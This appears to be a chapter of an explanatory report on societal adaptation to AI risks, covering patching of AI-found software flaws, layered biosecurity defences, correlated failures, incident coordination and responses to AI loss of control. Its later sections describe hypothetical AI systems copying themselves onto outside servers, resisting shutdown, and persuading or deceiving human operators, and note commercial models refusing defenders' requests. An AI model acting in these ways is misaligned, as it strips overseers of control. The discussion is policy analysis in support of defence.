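Software offers the best test so far of whether defenders can use a buffer. AI models have become very good at finding security flaws, and a developer that finds them first can warn the people who maintain the software. The *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio and colleagues) reports that new models increased the number of flaws found in some critical software by more than 1,000 percent.

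Repairs have not kept up. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its AI has found. In a critical review of the ledger, which Infosecurity Magazine reported in November 2026, the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed, only about 4 percent of the total, and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. The gap is too large to dismiss, though the real share may be higher if the ledger is out of date, and some of the flaws may be minor.

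Organizations with more money and staff can fix software flaws faster. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, according to the security journalist Brian Krebs. Volunteers maintain much of the open-source software that companies depend on, and they can't expand their work as quickly.

The technology site Clubic reported that more than 100,000 flaws had been recorded across all software in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. It also found that attackers still exploit only about 1.4 percent of known flaws. Because that share has not changed and there are twice as many flaws, attackers are exploiting about twice as many as before.

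A longer buffer and faster repairs can substitute for each other. Suppose a new model can find 6,000 flaws in important software, and maintainers fix 200 a month. After a six-month buffer, 4,800 remain for attackers with a similar model. Doubling the buffer to a year would leave 3,600, and so would fixing 400 a month for six months. Extra time is of little use if maintainers barely fix anything. Customers also have to install each repair before it protects them.

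### Avoid, defend, remedy

An adaptation buffer is the time defenders have to act, and *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi et al., 2024) provides a framework for working out what to do with it. The framework divides the path from an AI system to the damage it causes into five stages: someone develops the system, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm leads to a larger impact. Most AI rules act on the first two stages. Adaptation means reducing the damage at the other three, even if the rules have failed to stop the system from spreading.

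Bernardi and colleagues call the measures for those stages avoidance, defence and remedy. Their examples are election manipulation, attacks on infrastructure and a gradual loss of control, but the same steps apply to a biological attack. Suppose someone with a little laboratory training downloads an open-weight model and tries to start a pandemic.

| Stage | What the attacker achieves | Kind of measure | What others can do |
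|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Plans the attack and looks for materials | Avoidance | Screen DNA orders, investigate suspicious purchases, prosecute attempts |
| Initial harm | Releases the pathogen and infects the first people | Defence | Filter indoor air, wear masks, vaccinate in advance if a vaccine exists |
| Impact | Causes an epidemic | Remedy | Detect the outbreak, isolate cases, treat patients, develop new vaccines |

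Avoidance includes deterrence (the attacker may give up for fear of prison) and denial (the attacker may be unable to buy the DNA). Defence is meant to keep the release from infecting people if the attacker gets past both. Remedy is for when people are already infected.

At the last stage, weak measures that would each fail alone can succeed together. If each case of a disease would infect three others, isolation that halves transmission lowers that number to 1.5, and masks that cut transmission by 40 percent lower it to 1.8. The epidemic keeps growing with either measure alone. With both, each case infects an average of 0.9 others, and the outbreak dies out.

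None of these measures depends on who built the model, where it was published, or whether its developer obeyed the law, and many would also help in a natural pandemic. Bernardi and colleagues add that adaptation lets people keep more of AI's benefits. A model with no knowledge of virology can't help a terrorist or a medical student. If DNA suppliers screen orders well, it may be safer to let the model answer the student's questions.

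The drawback is that society has to maintain these defences even in years without an attack, and keep revising them. Bernardi and colleagues describe a repeating cycle of identifying risks, choosing responses, carrying them out and measuring the results. They acknowledge that this can be slow, as when governments took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood.

### When layers fail together

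Several imperfect defences can be very effective together if they fail independently. Suppose an attacker has to get past four layers, such as a model's safeguards, DNA screening, police work and outbreak control, and each stops 80 percent of the attempts that reach it. On average, 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.16 percent, of attempts would get past all four, which is fewer than two in 1,000.

The result is much worse if something can defeat all four layers at once. Let *c* be the share of attempts in which this happens. In the other attempts, each layer fails independently with probability *q*. If each layer still stops 80 percent of attempts overall, then *c* + (1 − *c*)*q* = 0.2, and the share of attempts that succeed is *c* + (1 − *c*)*q*⁴.

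| Attempts in which all four layers fail together | Attempts that succeed | Successes in 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.16% | 2 |
| 1% | 1.1% | 11 |
| 5% | 5.1% | 51 |
| 10% | 10% | 100 |
| 20% | 20% | 200 |

Testing each layer separately would give the same result in every row. If the layers fail together in 10 percent of attempts, about 60 times as many attacks succeed as when they fail independently. Adding a fifth layer with the same weakness would hardly help, so defenders should look for the shared cause first.

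In 2011, an earthquake cut the Fukushima nuclear plant off from the power grid, and the resulting tsunami flooded most of its backup generators. The plant had several sources of power for cooling its reactors, but the same event disabled nearly all of them.

An AI company's safeguards have a similar weakness, because a single theft of the model's weights can defeat several of them. The thief can immediately run the model without the company's filters and user monitoring, and can cheaply train away its refusals. The *Singapore Consensus* describes filtering the training data as currently the hardest safeguard to undo. DNA screening and outbreak control would still work after a theft, so the most valuable extra safeguards are usually outside the AI company.

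Companies that use AI to monitor other AI may create the same problem, since two systems trained in similar ways could miss the same things. Even independent layers of protection may not be enough to prevent the worst harms. If 0.16 percent of attempts succeed, the chance that at least one in a hundred attempts succeeds is about 15 percent, which is far too high for a pathogen that could end civilisation.

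### The evidence for resilience

Resilience is a society's ability to resist, absorb and recover from harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) adds a fourth step, adapting afterwards. A hospital, for example, can resist cyberattacks by requiring a second proof of identity at login, absorb an attack by isolating infected machines while backups keep essential services running, and recover by restoring data from offline copies. It can then adapt by reporting what happened so that others can prepare.

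Bengio and colleagues find little concrete evidence of how well such measures work against AI risks. Many are at an early stage, and few have been systematically evaluated. The examples they cite come largely from risks that didn't involve AI. Offline backups, for instance, let a company restore its systems without paying a ransom, whether a person or an AI wrote the attack software. But this experience doesn't show how well defences would cope with thousands of AI agents attacking at once.

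One weak point can also undo good preparation elsewhere. After Hurricane Sandy struck New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still delayed because damaged roads and railways kept airline staff from getting to work. Similarly, a hospital with good cybersecurity might have to close if an attack shut down its water supply.

AI can also help defenders. Google's Big Sleep agent reportedly stopped attackers from exploiting a software flaw in 2025. But the same skills help attackers. Bengio and colleagues cite a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. A government can't assume that the defensive uses of a new model will outweigh the harmful ones.

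Funding for resilience is small compared with investment in AI itself. The UK's AI Security Institute has awarded up to £4 million in grants for protecting society's systems, and a fund set up by Microsoft and OpenAI has $2 million. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion, but AI resilience is only one of the causes that money is for. OpenAI's Stargate data-centre project alone involves pledges of $500 billion over four years. Companies have little reason to spend more on resilience, because most of the benefit goes to other people.

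The lack of evidence is a reason to test resilience measures, and many are cheap to test. A city can practise restarting its power grid, and a health department can time how long it takes to trace the contacts of an imaginary patient. Such drills can at least expose plans that don't work, even though nobody can safely stage a real catastrophe to test them.

### Reporting and responding to incidents

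California and New York already require large developers to report serious incidents to state officials. A report helps prevent the next breach only if it reaches people who can act on it. A shared system for urgent reports might have helped OpenAI discover sooner that its models were linked to the attack on Hugging Face.

Reports of near misses are also valuable because they let people learn without a disaster. American pilots can report them confidentially to NASA, and the aviation regulator usually waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report within ten days. AI companies might be more open about small failures if a regulator offered similar protection, although that protection would have to exclude deliberate or repeated violations.

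*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that AI companies plan carefully to prevent failures but say little about how they would work with others after one. Even prevention that works 99 percent of the time is unlikely to stop every failure. Mengesha points to other fields that plan this coordination in advance. The International Health Regulations require governments to report certain disease outbreaks quickly, and nuclear authorities use a common scale for accidents so that they don't have to argue about terms during one.

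Mengesha proposes a registry of response plans. A public authority would write scenarios, such as a model that has copied itself onto outside servers but isn't getting more capable. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan listing what would make them act, the steps they would take and the resources they would commit. The authority would then look for gaps. If an AI company's plan relied on a cloud provider to shut down certain servers within an hour, and the provider's plan allowed a day, the two companies could resolve the conflict before an emergency.

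Companies have reasons to keep their plans vague, as they do with their safety frameworks. Mengesha therefore proposes linking good plans to benefits such as government contracts, and possibly making companies post a bond that they lose if they don't act as promised. This might work when the triggers for action are clear, but it would be harder to enforce when people disagree about whether a model has become dangerous, which is also when a plan would be most useful.

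Defenders also need tools that work in an emergency. According to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), Hugging Face used an open-weight model after commercial models refused to help it. It recommended keeping the safeguards on commercial models but having a vetted alternative, like the one it had used, ready on one's own machines. A rule that removed all capable open-weight models would therefore take a tool away from defenders as well as attackers, unless developers gave trusted defenders another form of access.

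In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) proposes ways to respond to AI systems that have already escaped human control. If the loss of control is accidental, for instance because many AI agents are interacting too fast for people to follow, he recommends automatic circuit breakers, like those that halt trading when share prices crash. If an AI is deliberately resisting, he recommends measures that escalate as needed, from isolating a few machines to shutting down networks, data centres and finally power supplies. Responders would have to remove the AI before turning anything back on, because a hidden copy could restart the crisis.

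The last of these measures, cutting off power on a large scale, could itself be a catastrophe that threatens the lives of billions of people. Officials might therefore hesitate until it was too late. Gruetzemacher proposes preparing society for the shutdown with secure supplies of food and medicine and backup power for essential services. If officials knew that people could survive the shutdown, they would be more willing to order it in time.

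### Harm that nobody can recover from

The main objection to aiming for resilience is that people cannot recover from irreversible harm. To avoid it, they have to rely on preventing breaches and stopping them before the damage becomes permanent.

Toner accepts that her strategy doesn't cover loss of control. She argues that people have a long history of adapting to dangerous tools in the hands of criminals, but none of dealing with machines that are smarter and more capable than humans. A buffer also requires defenders to get access to an ability before attackers do. If the first model with a dangerous ability is itself the attacker, there may be no buffer.

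Bernardi and colleagues apply their framework to loss of control, but mainly to a gradual kind, in which companies, governments and armies hand more and more decisions to AI because it seems efficient. Regulators could limit automation in high-stakes decisions, require human approval, and remove AI systems that make bad decisions. These measures work only while people still have the authority to carry them out, so they suit a slow loss of control better than a sudden one.

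Gruetzemacher goes further, arguing that preparation can make some otherwise irreversible outcomes reversible. He separates cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. An AI that could keep its own power stations running might be impossible to stop. If people could always shut down each station by hand, and no software could prevent them, stopping the AI would be extremely costly but possible. Even a superintelligent system would have to obey physical laws, so safeguards based on those laws should be harder to defeat than ordinary software.

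This is a promising idea, and engineers could start on parts of it now. But an AI that can't override a switch might persuade or deceive the person beside it. Someone also has to notice the escape in time, and Gruetzemacher's plan doesn't cover detection. He suggests that strong defences might deter an AI from attempting a takeover. That is possible, but it depends on how the AI would weigh its chances.

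Mengesha wants much more planning for failure but still thinks prevention should take priority for risks to humanity's existence. For a sudden loss of control, that means relying mainly on rules for the few companies that can build the most capable systems.
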